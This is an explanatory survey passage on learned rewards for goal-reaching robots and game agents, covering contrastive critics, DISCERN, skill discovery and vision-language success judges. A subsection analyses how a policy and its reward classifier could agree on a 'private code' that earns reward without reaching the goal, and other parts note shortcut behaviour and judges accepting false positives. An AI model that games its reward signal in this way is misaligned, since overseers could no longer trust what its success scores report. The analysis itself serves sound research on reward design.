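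Using more coordinates does not always help. With every eigenvector included, any two different squares of the corridor are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the distance does not show how close they are. This fits the finding of *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) that the lowest dimensions are the most useful for rewards. It may also explain why *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports success with two Laplacian dimensions but not with 20.

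Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the distance can even grow while an agent walks towards its goal. They fixed this by dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. With all coordinates included, the squared distance is then proportional to the average time a random walk takes to go from one state to the other and back. In the corridor, the squared distances from D become 3, 2 and 1, which are the numbers of steps. In their experiments, agents with the rescaled distance needed less than half as many training steps.

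The method needs data that covers the whole space. Wu and colleagues collected theirs in grid mazes by having the agent move randomly from random starting points. A robot that can't reach the far end of a building by moving randomly would learn no useful coordinates for that area.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

The methods so far learn a distance, use it as a reward and then train a value function on this reward. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, learn the value function directly. They define the reward as the probability of being at the goal at the next step, multiplied by a constant:

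$$r_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, p(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

The value of an action is then the discounted probability of being at the goal at some later step:

$$Q_g(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, p(s_{t+k+1} = g \mid s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

In the corridor, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose that after its first move the robot takes the shortest route to D and stays there. If it first goes north from A, it arrives after three moves, and the value is $0.1 \times (0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 0.9^2 = 0.81$. If it first walks west into the wall, it arrives one move later, and the value is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If the robot instead reaches D after three moves but leaves at once and never returns, the value is only $0.1 \times 0.81 \approx 0.08$. The value therefore depends on whether the robot stays at the goal as well as whether it gets there.

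The agent never has to compute these probabilities. It trains a classifier, the *critic*, to tell states that really came later from states picked at random:

1. Draw a state and an action from memory, such as A and north.
2. Draw a number of steps, with probability 0.1 for one step, 0.09 for two, 0.081 for three and so on.
3. Take the state that many steps later in the same episode as a positive example.
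4. Take a future state from a random other point in memory as a negative example.
5. Train the critic to tell the two apart.
6. Train the policy to choose actions for which the critic gives the goal a high score.

The critic's score $f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$ multiplies a vector for the state and action by a vector for the goal. Training maximises $\log \sigma(f)$ for positive examples and $\log(1 - \sigma(f))$ for negative ones, where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The best possible score satisfies

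$$e^{f^*(s,a,g)} = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \frac{Q_g(s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g)$ is the goal's share of the random states. If D makes up a quarter of them, going north from A gets $0.81/0.25 = 3.24$ and walking into the wall gets about 2.92. The classifier's probabilities are 0.76 and 0.74. Dividing by $p(g)$ changes both numbers by the same factor, so the better action stays ahead.

AGILE's reward model has an optimum of the same form, which is why it began to reject successes as they became more common. Contrastive reinforcement learning also gives a common goal a lower score, but this does no harm because the policy only compares actions for the same goal. The method uses no threshold or separate reward model. However, its critic can only be used to determine which move makes D more likely, not whether the agent has reached D.

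The theory is also more complicated than the corridor example suggests. The agent's memory contains episodes with many different goals, so the critic estimates the value of a mixture of policies instead of the policy for D. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy improves only if the algorithm discards episodes that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been pursuing the goal it reached. This filter could hurt performance, so their main experiments leave it out.

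With simulated state readings, their agent was the only one to solve the hardest task, which was to move an object from one bin to another without demonstrations or partial rewards. With camera images, it succeeded less than half of the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress. When the camera moved with the robot's hand and the object was out of view at first, the success rate at pushing dropped from 75% to about 35%.

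### Deeper networks and curved spaces

Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. The critic measures the distance between the two vectors instead of multiplying them, and is trained to pick the true future out of a batch of candidates. The table shows how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal.

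| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Robot arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, winding maze (U4) | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid, open floor | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal, and with 16 it walked. In the winding maze, the four-layer critic gave high values to places near the start that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall, the mistake of treating A as close to D. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze.

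Deep networks might do better because they collect better data by exploring more, or because they learn more from the same data. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on episodes that a third network collected. When the collector was deep, the deep network did much better than the shallow one, but when the collector was shallow, both did badly. So depth helped with both exploration and learning, and neither benefit was enough alone.

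Adding layers did not always help. When agents learned only from a fixed dataset, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse on two of three tasks. In the two humanoid mazes, the standard algorithm SAC learned faster than the 64-layer agents at first and ended with about the same performance. Adding layers also lengthened training, from 17 hours with 64 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in one series of runs in the U-shaped maze.

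Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, argue that much of this depth compensates for the wrong geometry. Routes through a maze branch like a tree, and a tree's branches soon run out of room in flat space. In *hyperbolic* space, the room around a point grows much faster with distance. Klein and colleagues kept the contrastive objective and measured distances between the vectors in hyperbolic space. In the humanoid's U-shaped maze, their 64-layer agent spent about 240 steps at the goal, against about 100 for the 1,024-layer network, and trained more than 12 times faster. (The 159 steps in the table seem to come from a longer run, since training took 47 hours there.)

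Wang and colleagues presented a 256-layer humanoid's vault over the wall as a new capability, but Klein and colleagues regard such vaults as a bad shortcut caused by the critic's bias towards straight lines. They saw a 16-layer agent vault the wall, land in the goal region and fall, which ended the episode. Their own agent walked round the corner and stood at the goal, although goals behind the inner wall remained difficult for both kinds of agent.

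On an open floor, the hyperbolic agent did worse than the ordinary one when the humanoid only had to walk across, until the team made the hyperbolic space almost flat. It did better when a four-legged robot had to push a ball, perhaps because the robot has to walk around the ball to push it the right way. Hyperbolic distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent one-way moves. For example, a robot can drop a block off a table in one step, but it can never get the block back if it can't reach the floor. Asymmetric distances exist, but Wang and colleagues found that agents using one performed poorly in one of their mazes.

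Other work from 2026 addresses what the critic learns from. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a bias that appears when episodes can end in failure. The positive examples are states the agent went on to reach, so a move that often destroys the robot can look as good as a safe one, much like the risky route in Hartikainen and colleagues' example. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) gives the critic a sequence of actions instead of one, and *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the futures a critic learns from when it has only a fixed dataset.

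*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) separates recognising the right goal from ranking actions. In the corridor, a critic can do the first well and still fail at the second. If it assigns 0.75 to both of the robot's moves, it is almost perfectly accurate as a classifier, but the equal values give the robot no basis for choosing to go north rather than into the wall.

### Goals that no single state can express

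Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a set of constraints on states. A goal image is the strictest kind, because it fixes everything in view. The instruction "put any red block on any blue one" fixes very little. With three red and three blue blocks on a table of 25 squares, about 57 million arrangements have exactly one red block on a blue one and the other four blocks on squares of their own. A goal image shows only one of these arrangements, so an agent given that image must use the right pair, build the stack on the right square and put the other four blocks where the image shows them. If it stacks a different pair, it has satisfied the instruction but may still be far from its goal, however well it measures distance.

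Engineers often loosen the constraints on a goal by hand. In the mazes of Wang and colleagues, the goal is only a position, so the humanoid's posture doesn't matter. This works because somebody knew which part of the state was important. The four-legged robot of Venkattaramanujam and colleagues has a state of 41 numbers, including the angle and speed of every joint. When the team used complete states as goals, they chose only stable poses because they did not expect any policy to learn to reach every possible state.

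Wu and colleagues wanted to measure distances between complete states, but their goal specified only a position. They filled in the missing numbers from an arbitrary state at that position, so the reward was higher for arriving at one particular speed. They also tried leaving out speed, which discards some of the information that determines where the robot can go next. Both versions still outperformed the other rewards they tested.

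Contrastive reinforcement learning partly solves this problem, because the probabilities of being in different states can be added. The value of reaching *any* state with a red block on a blue one is the sum of the values of all such states. An agent could estimate this sum from the states in its memory that satisfy the sentence, but it would first need a classifier like those of AGILE and IMAGINE to recognise them. An agent that practises on goal images and later receives instructions also needs a way to match each sentence to a suitable image.

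## Rewarding final states that reveal which goal was pursued

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish that swim on their own. If an agent's goal is a screenshot from earlier in the game, the fish distort pixel distance as the drifting cloud did. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele et al., 2018) proposes testing instead whether the last frame of an episode is enough to guess which screenshot was the goal. The paper's agent, DISCERN (short for "Discriminative Embedding Reward Networks"), learns this test together with its policy, without a teacher or labels.

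### Mutual information between goal and outcome

*Mutual information* measures how much observing one quantity reveals about another. For the goal $g$ and the final state $s_T$, it is

$$I(g; s_T) = H(g) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(g \mid s_T)\right]$$

The entropy $H(g)$ is the uncertainty about the goal before the episode, and $p(g \mid s_T)$ is the probability that the goal was $g$, given how the episode ended. With four equally likely screenshots, the entropy is 2 bits. If the submarine's last position always reveals the goal, the mutual information is also 2 bits. It is 1 bit if the position narrows the choice to two screenshots, and zero if the submarine drifts the same way whatever its goal.

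Computing $p(g \mid s_T)$ exactly would require knowing how often the policy ends up in each state for each goal. DISCERN instead trains a classifier $q_\phi(g \mid s_T)$ to guess the goal. On average, a guess can't beat the true probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(g \mid s_T)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(g \mid s_T)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot \mid s_T)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot \mid s_T)\right)\right] \geq 0$$

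The right-hand side measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match. Putting $q_\phi$ in place of $p$ therefore gives a *variational lower bound* on the mutual information:

$$I(g; s_T) \geq H(g) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(g \mid s_T)\right]$$

The entropy of the goal depends on neither the policy nor the classifier, so Warde-Farley and colleagues drop it and maximise the rest:

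$$O_{\text{DISCERN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(g \mid s_T)\right]$$

The classifier learns to predict the goal from the final state, which is an ordinary classification problem. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $\log q_\phi(g \mid s_T)$ at the last step and zero before. The classifier therefore serves as the agent's goal-achievement function.

### The guessing game

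Warde-Farley and colleagues describe this as a cooperative game between two parts of the agent. The imitator, which is the policy, receives a goal image and acts for a fixed number of steps. The teacher, which is the classifier, then receives the last state and has to pick the goal out of a list of candidates. Both players do well only if the teacher picks correctly, whereas AGILE's classifier learns to reject whatever its agent produces.

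An episode goes as follows:

1. The agent draws a goal image at random from a buffer of 1,024 of its own past observations.
2. It acts for 50 steps in a game, or 100 in a simulated control task. Occasionally it puts its current observation into the buffer in place of an old one.
3. It draws $K$ other images from the buffer as decoys. The experiments used four.
4. A network $e$ turns the last state, the goal and the decoys into vectors of length one.
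5. The teacher compares the last state with each candidate by cosine similarity, and training adjusts $e$ to make the goal more likely.
6. The policy receives its reward.

The teacher's probability for the goal is a softmax over the similarities, in which $d_k$ are the decoys:

$$\hat{q}(g \mid s_T) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, e(s_T)^\top e(g)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\, e(s_T)^\top e(g)\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\left(\beta\, e(s_T)^\top e(d_k)\right)}$$

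The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar candidate. Warde-Farley and colleagues set it to $K+1$. With three decoys and $\beta = 4$, an episode might turn out like this:

| Candidate | Cosine with last state | $\exp(4 \times \text{cosine})$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.9 | 36.6 | 0.89 |
| Decoy 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Decoy 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
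| Decoy 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The objective suggests a reward of $\log 0.89 \approx -0.12$, but DISCERN uses the positive part of the cosine:

$$r = \max\left(0,\; e(s_T)^\top e(g)\right) = 0.9$$

This reward does not depend on which decoys were drawn. If the first decoy had looked much like the goal, with a cosine of 0.85, the probability would have dropped to 0.53 for the same behaviour, but the reward would still be 0.9.

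DISCERN applies hindsight relabelling to a quarter of the episodes, replacing the goal with one of the last three frames and setting the reward to 1. The teacher also trains on these episodes, so frames close in time get similar vectors.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot control

The fish in Seaquest swim the same way whatever the agent's goal is, so their final positions say nothing about it. A teacher that compared fish would sometimes choose a decoy whose fish happened to match, and training reduces such errors by giving the fish less weight. The submarine's position does reveal the goal once the policy responds to it. After training, the agent matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish. (Relabelling pulls slightly the other way, because in a frame from a moment ago the fish are in almost the same place too.)

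DISCERN takes its objective from *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which shows the same effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. The agent sees two digits and can raise or lower the value of either one, but the environment picks a random drawing of the new digit. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of drawings but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent's mutual information corresponded to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes, so it had learned without labels to treat different drawings of the same digit as the same result.

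Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary distance rewards belong to the same family. If the classifier is a fixed normal distribution centred on the current state, $\log q$ is a negative squared distance to the goal plus a constant. They let this classifier learn only its spread in each direction, and tested it on a point that random gusts push around in only one of two directions. The learned spread was 0.37 in the calm direction and 1.65 in the windy one, so an error in the calm direction counts about four and a half times as much in the reward as one in the windy direction.

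Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, proved a general version for agents that maximise the mutual information between their skills and future states. Such an agent can ignore any feature that it cannot influence and doesn't affect what it can influence, without losing any mutual information. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and learns the simplest among equally good policies and representations. Bastankhah and colleagues did not enforce this simplicity in their experiments, where they added random noise to the observations in a maze, a walking task and a simulated kitchen. The learned representation still varied at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant features than with the noise.

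Controllability is a questionable standard of success when someone cares about the part the agent can't control. In an example from Bastankhah and colleagues, a door is open or locked at random. The agent reaches the door by the same moves in both cases, so their recommended goal representation does not distinguish the two outcomes. A person who asked the agent to be at an open door would count half of these arrivals as failures.

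### Could the two players agree on a private code?

High mutual information does not require the agent to reach its goal. Suppose four goals show the submarine in the four corners of the screen, and the agent always goes to the next corner clockwise from its goal. Its last position identifies the goal, so the mutual information is still 2 bits. A teacher that could learn any rule would learn this one and reward the agent for following it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) says the objective "simply seeks any mapping" between skills and states.

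DISCERN's teacher can't learn the clockwise rule because it uses the same embedding for goals and final states. If the goal was the top left corner and the submarine ended in the top right, the teacher would have to score the top left higher than the top right. But the last frame has a cosine similarity of 1 with an identical picture of the top right corner, and no other candidate can exceed that.

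Other codes would still work. For example, the embedding could give mirror-image positions the same vector, and the agent could then go right whenever the goal is on the left. The teacher would be unable to distinguish the goal from a decoy only when the decoys included the goal's mirror image. With 100 distinct positions and four decoys, this happens in about 4% of episodes, so the agent would lose little reward.

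Relabelling discourages such codes because it gives the full reward for reaching the goal itself, regardless of the embedding. This is the only dependable reward early in training, when the embedding is close to random. The policy should therefore start by heading for the real goal, and the teacher then learns from that behaviour.

Warde-Farley and colleagues tested the learned reward and relabelling separately. With the learned reward alone, the agent reached 11.4% of its goals in Seaquest and 8% in another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. With relabelling alone, it reached 12% and 11.4%, about as many as an agent acting at random. Both parts are therefore necessary, and sharing the embedding did not prevent the agent without relabelling from failing. These scores don't show that a private code caused that failure, since an agent that had learned nothing would score just as badly. The teacher's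 accuracy would distinguish the two cases, because it would be high with a private code and near chance if the agent had learned nothing.

Private codes arise when goals and states have no common embedding. Choi and colleagues gave an agent goals as coordinates and trained a linear classifier to relate them to places in a room. The classifier recovered the room's two dimensions, but only up to rotation and reflection. An agent with the goal "top right" might therefore reliably go to the bottom left, and the classifier would count every trip as a success.

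### How well DISCERN reached its goals

For the two Atari games, Warde-Farley and colleagues wrote a detector that finds the player's character on the screen. A goal counted as achieved if the character's final position was within 10% of the playable area of its position in the goal image, both horizontally and vertically. They compared DISCERN with three other rewards, keeping the policy network and the relabelling the same:

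- **Pixel distance** compares the last frame directly with the goal image.
- **The autoencoder** uses a similar embedding to DISCERN's, but trains it to reconstruct image features instead of to guess the goal.
- **The adversarial reward** comes from a network that learns to distinguish a pair of identical goal images from a pair made up of the last frame and the goal.

DISCERN reached a large share of the goals in both games, and the other three agents did not learn to reach them reliably. The detector checks only the character's position, which suits a method that learns to ignore everything else, but it applied the same criterion to all four agents.

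The next tests used simulated devices, such as a jointed arm or a cart with a pole on it, which the agent saw through a camera. Each device had 100 goals, with 20 trials per goal. Most goals came from 25 steps of random movement, so they were not chosen to be difficult. DISCERN did better than the other rewards on several devices but not all.

On the cart, the DISCERN agent learned to match the cart's position but not the angle of the pole. The autoencoder agent matched both when the pole hung down and neither when it pointed up. DISCERN's result shows a weakness in using controllability as the standard, because the agent may never try to control what it can't control at first. If it can't yet balance the pole, the pole's angle carries no information about the goal, so training doesn't push the teacher to use the angle. The agent then gets little reward for learning to balance.

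No method reached more than a negligible share of the goals on the manipulator, an arm with a gripper and a ball, although DISCERN controlled more of the arm's dimensions than the others.

In DeepMind Lab, a 3D world seen in first person, the agent learned to place the wall and the horizon roughly where the goal image had them, but not to go to the position where the image was taken. Many places in a room offer a similar view, and the teacher presumably accepted them. These are false positives if the goal is to reach a particular spot.

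DISCERN also bases its reward only on the last state, after a fixed number of steps, so the agent gains nothing by reaching the goal early. Warde-Farley and colleagues considered ending episodes once the embedding indicates success, but warned that a poorly trained embedding would end them too soon.

### Skills that are only numbers

DISCERN's goals are images, so a person can look at one and check the result. Variational intrinsic control (VIC), the method of Gregor and colleagues, gives the policy only an abstract code. In one experiment, the code is a number from 1 to 30, and the agent moves around a grid. The agent succeeds under a number by ending up where a classifier predicts that number. At first, the numbers have no meaning. If the agent happens to end up in the bottom left slightly more often under 17, the classifier starts to predict 17 there, which increases the agent's reward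 for going there under 17. By the end, different numbers led to different parts of the grid.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, scaled the idea up to simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, gives a reward at every step:

$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $z$ is the skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With 20 equally likely skills, the reward is $\log 0.9 + \log 20 \approx 2.9$ for a state from which the classifier gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, and zero if that probability is 1/20, the same as chance.

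VIC learns how often to draw each skill, and in Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison it soon drew only a handful. DIAYN draws all skills with equal probability. It also trains each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which makes the skills more distinct.

| Method | Goal the policy receives | What the classifier looks at | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance reward | A state | Nothing, since it is fixed | Being close to that state |
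| DISCERN | An image from the agent's past | The last state, the goal and decoys | Resembling the goal in ways that identify it |
| VIC | A code | The first and last states | Ending where the classifier expects that code |
| DIAYN | A code | Every state | Visiting states where the classifier expects that code |

With DIAYN, a two-legged simulated runner learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned many curved walks but never a straight one. By this standard, falling over is as good a skill as running, because both are easy to recognise. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that even slight differences between states can be enough to tell two skills apart. Besides using randomness, they address this by restricting what the classifier sees. When it saw only the four-legged robot's centre of mass, the skills had to differ in where the robot went,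 which made them more useful for navigation.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that recognisable skills are not always useful. They adapted hindsight relabelling to DIAYN by replacing the skill code with one that the classifier infers from the last state. For a simulated humanoid with 1,000 skills, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 10% to 76%. They also took states from trained walking agents, used the classifier to choose matching skills and measured how closely the humanoid reproduced those states' velocities. Relabelling increased the squared error from 0.33 to 1.57. With 20 skills, it improved both measures, so they do not always conflict, but accuracy alone does not show that an agent can do what someone wants.

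Learned classifiers also discourage exploration, a problem that Gregor and colleagues had already noticed. When the agent enters a new state, the classifier has no data about it and guesses badly, so the reward is low. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, train several classifiers and pay a bonus when they disagree:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(z \mid s)\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\left[q_i(z \mid s)\right]$$

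With two classifiers and two skills, both classifiers predict 50:50 in a familiar state that the skills visit equally often, so the bonus is zero. In a new state, one might predict 90:10 and the other 10:90. Their average is still 50:50, but because they disagree, the bonus is about 0.53 bits. It disappears once the classifiers have been trained on the state enough to agree. Agents with the bonus learned more distinguishable skills in a grid world and across 57 Atari games.

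### Where newer methods get their meaning from

Some researchers concluded that mutual information was the wrong objective. METRA, a skill-learning method from 2024, replaced it with one that rewards skills for travelling far, where distance depends on the number of steps between states. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's representation learning still approximately maximises a bound on mutual information, and that its policy maximises mutual information plus a term for exploration. They used this analysis to build a simpler method, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. Their result suggests that the older methods mainly lacked an incentive to explore.

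Better exploration still doesn't make a skill meaningful to a person. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that mutual information only attaches behaviours to codes, and that something else must determine which behaviours are worth having. It uses competitive games for this, so a movement is worth learning if it helps to win. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) starts from recorded reference motions and builds the space of skills around them. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) relies on people's judgements, and *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to give more reward to skills that people would prefer. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) extends DIAYN's trick of restricting what the classifier sees.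 It uses several classifiers, each of which sees a different part of the observations. In all of these methods, people still influence what counts as a skill, through games, recordings, ratings or the choice of observations.

*UpSkill* (2026) applies the objective to language models. It makes a model's answers to the same problem vary according to a code, which is useful when only one of several attempts needs to be correct.

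*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) distinguishes learning skills from *empowerment*, which corresponds to the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state. Its agent seeks out states that are good starting points for many skills. In Crafter, a survival game, this led it to build a house without any reward specific to houses.

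## Vision-language models as judges of success

DISCERN learns which outcomes an agent can control, but its training doesn't connect any of them to instructions such as "fold the laundry". A vision-language model has learned what folded laundry looks like from a huge collection of images and text, so an agent can use it as its goal-achievement function instead of learning one from scratch.

In an early version, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the vision-language model Flamingo to answer whether a video shows a finished task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 robot reward models that build on pretrained networks of this kind. Five designs cover most of what an agent might use:

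| Design | Input | Output | How it becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-sentence similarity | A camera image and a sentence | A similarity score | Paid at every step |
| Question to a frozen model | A task description and a few images | Yes or no | A bonus for the whole episode |
| Fine-tuned success detector | An instruction and frames from the attempt | A probability or a grade | Paid once, at the end |
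| Progress model | An instruction and one or two images | How far along the task is | Paid every few steps, or added as shaping |
| The policy's own encoder | The final image and images of past successes | Closeness to the nearest successes | Paid once, at the end |

### Comparing an image with a sentence

CLIP, a model from 2021, has one network for images and one for text, and its training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The similarity between a camera image and a goal sentence can therefore serve as a reward straight away. Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, tested a version of this idea called VLM-RM. For vectors of length one with cosine similarity $c$, its reward comes to

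$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c)^2$$

A cosine of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.72 and a cosine of 0.30 gives 0.76, so even a clear improvement in the match changes the reward very little.

Tasks with several stages cause a more serious problem. In the test, an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal square. Picking up the key does not make the scene look more like the agent standing on the goal square, and the agent failed to learn the task from this reward. Writing a separate sentence for each stage and adding up the scene's similarities to them did not help either.

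Choi and colleagues' own method divides an expert's run into 20 ordered stages and stores a sentence and two example images for each. A formula corrects CLIP's scores using these 40 images, without further training, and gives the probability $p(n \mid o)$ that image $o$ belongs to stage $n$. The reward is

$$\hat{r}(o) = \sum_{n=1}^{20} w_n\, p(n \mid o)$$

with weights $w_n$ that rise from 0 to 19. If the model puts 70% on a stage with weight 10 and 30% on the next, the reward is 10.3, or 0.54 after dividing by the maximum. An image that resembles none of the examples gets zero.

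With this reward, the agent solved the task almost every time within a million steps. It learned faster than an agent whose reward used the simulator's true distances to the subgoals. Since the sentences alone had failed, most of the useful information probably came from the example images, which makes the method closer to AGILE than the word "language" suggests. The method failed to teach a simulated humanoid to get up from the floor, partly because the check for unfamiliar images accepted irrelevant poses that looked similar.

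### A yes/no question to a frozen model

Larger vision-language models can answer questions about several images at once. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, use GPT-5.5 as a success verifier without changing it. Their method, VLMeg, puts most of its effort into choosing what to show the model:

1. Before training, VLMeg fine-tunes a video generator on three to five videos of an expert doing the task.
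2. At the start of each episode, the generator takes the robot's first camera image and produces a video in which the robot completes the task from there.
3. During the episode, a small network compares every camera image with the last part of this video. If no image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95, the episode counts as a failure and GPT-5.5 never sees it.
4. Otherwise, VLMeg picks the image that best matches the end of the video. GPT-5.5 receives it together with the episode's first image, the last frame of the generated video and a description of the task, and answers 1 or 0.

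With $b$ for this answer, the reward at every step of the episode is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{expl}} + 10\,b$$

The first term rewards the robot for following the generated video, so that it reaches promising states often enough for the verifier to have something to judge.

The choice of reference images mattered in a small test. On 20 images of a simulated faucet, the model was right every time when it also saw the reference images, and 42% of the time when it didn't. In a second set of 20 images, the robot's arm was in a different position than in the reference images. The model accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures in that set, so its answers did not help distinguish successes from failures.

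On all 12 simulated tasks, agents that started from scratch did better with VLMeg than with any of five other rewards based on vision-language models. When Liu and colleagues removed the verifier, agents collected rewards for moving the arm like the expert without moving the object. Always showing the verifier the last image made it less accurate, because the arm often hid the object or had moved on. Replacing GPT-5.5 with an open eight-billion-parameter model made the agents perform much worse. A real robot arm also learned three tasks with VLMeg, with a person stepping in less and less often to guide it.

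### Models fine-tuned to detect success

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained an open vision-language model specifically to judge robot videos. It sees the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the final frame from any other camera. Instead of writing an explanation, it scores the two answers "true" and "false". Leaving out two small correction terms, the probability of success is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}}$$

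where $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the scores for "true" and "false" and $T = 0.9$. If "true" scores 1.8 higher, the probability is about 0.88. A judgement takes a quarter of a second, and a thousand of them cost about 19 cents in computing time.

Chen fine-tuned the model on 52,598 episodes. About a fifth of these had labels that other models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed on. On new recordings of a robot type from the training data, RoboJev reached a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the model it started from. On robots and laboratories outside the robot-specific training, RoboJev dropped to 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%. Its probabilities were also less accurate there, with an average error of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the robot type from the training data. Chen did not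 train a policy on these judgements.

A success detector can also give partial credit. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains models to grade the final state of an attempt from its full video, on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (a perfect result). Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team created failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos and by cutting some of those videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Changing the instructions reverses hindsight relabelling, since it turns successes into failures. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

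They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different judges. A person rewarded only full successes, while both models gave grades from 1 to 5. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Judge during training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

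With twenty trials, results can vary a lot by chance, but the differences between RoboReward and the general robotics model are large. Neither model had extra training for these two tasks.

### Models that predict progress

A single grade at the end of an attempt doesn't show which part went well. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2026) trains three separate judges from one vision-language model so that they can be compared. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, another picks which of two images is closer to the goal, and the third judges whether the task is complete. The training labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame 30% of the way through a demonstration gets the label 0.3, whatever the robot has done by then.

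The progress judge was within 0.2 of this label about half the time and matched it exactly in 14% of cases. It was still useful for training. Wu and colleagues trained agents on simulated manipulation tasks, starting from a policy learned by imitation and getting a new reward from the judge every ten steps.

| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Which image is closer | 56.6% |
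| Task complete or not | 57.0% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
| The simulator's true reward | 60.7% |

Progress scored higher, but the results varied by about two points between evaluation runs, and the team trained only one policy per reward. The model without fine-tuning reached 57.6% when asked whether the task was complete. So the table is weak evidence that progress is a better signal than completion. Comparing two images took seven seconds per judgement, while the other two judges took less than half a second.

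Researchers can also use progress scores to choose training data. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks on real robots, kept the attempts, or beginnings of attempts, that looked promising, and trained the policy to imitate them. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 38% to 57% at putting a toy giraffe in a bowl. When the scores came from the original model instead, success fell on two of the tasks.

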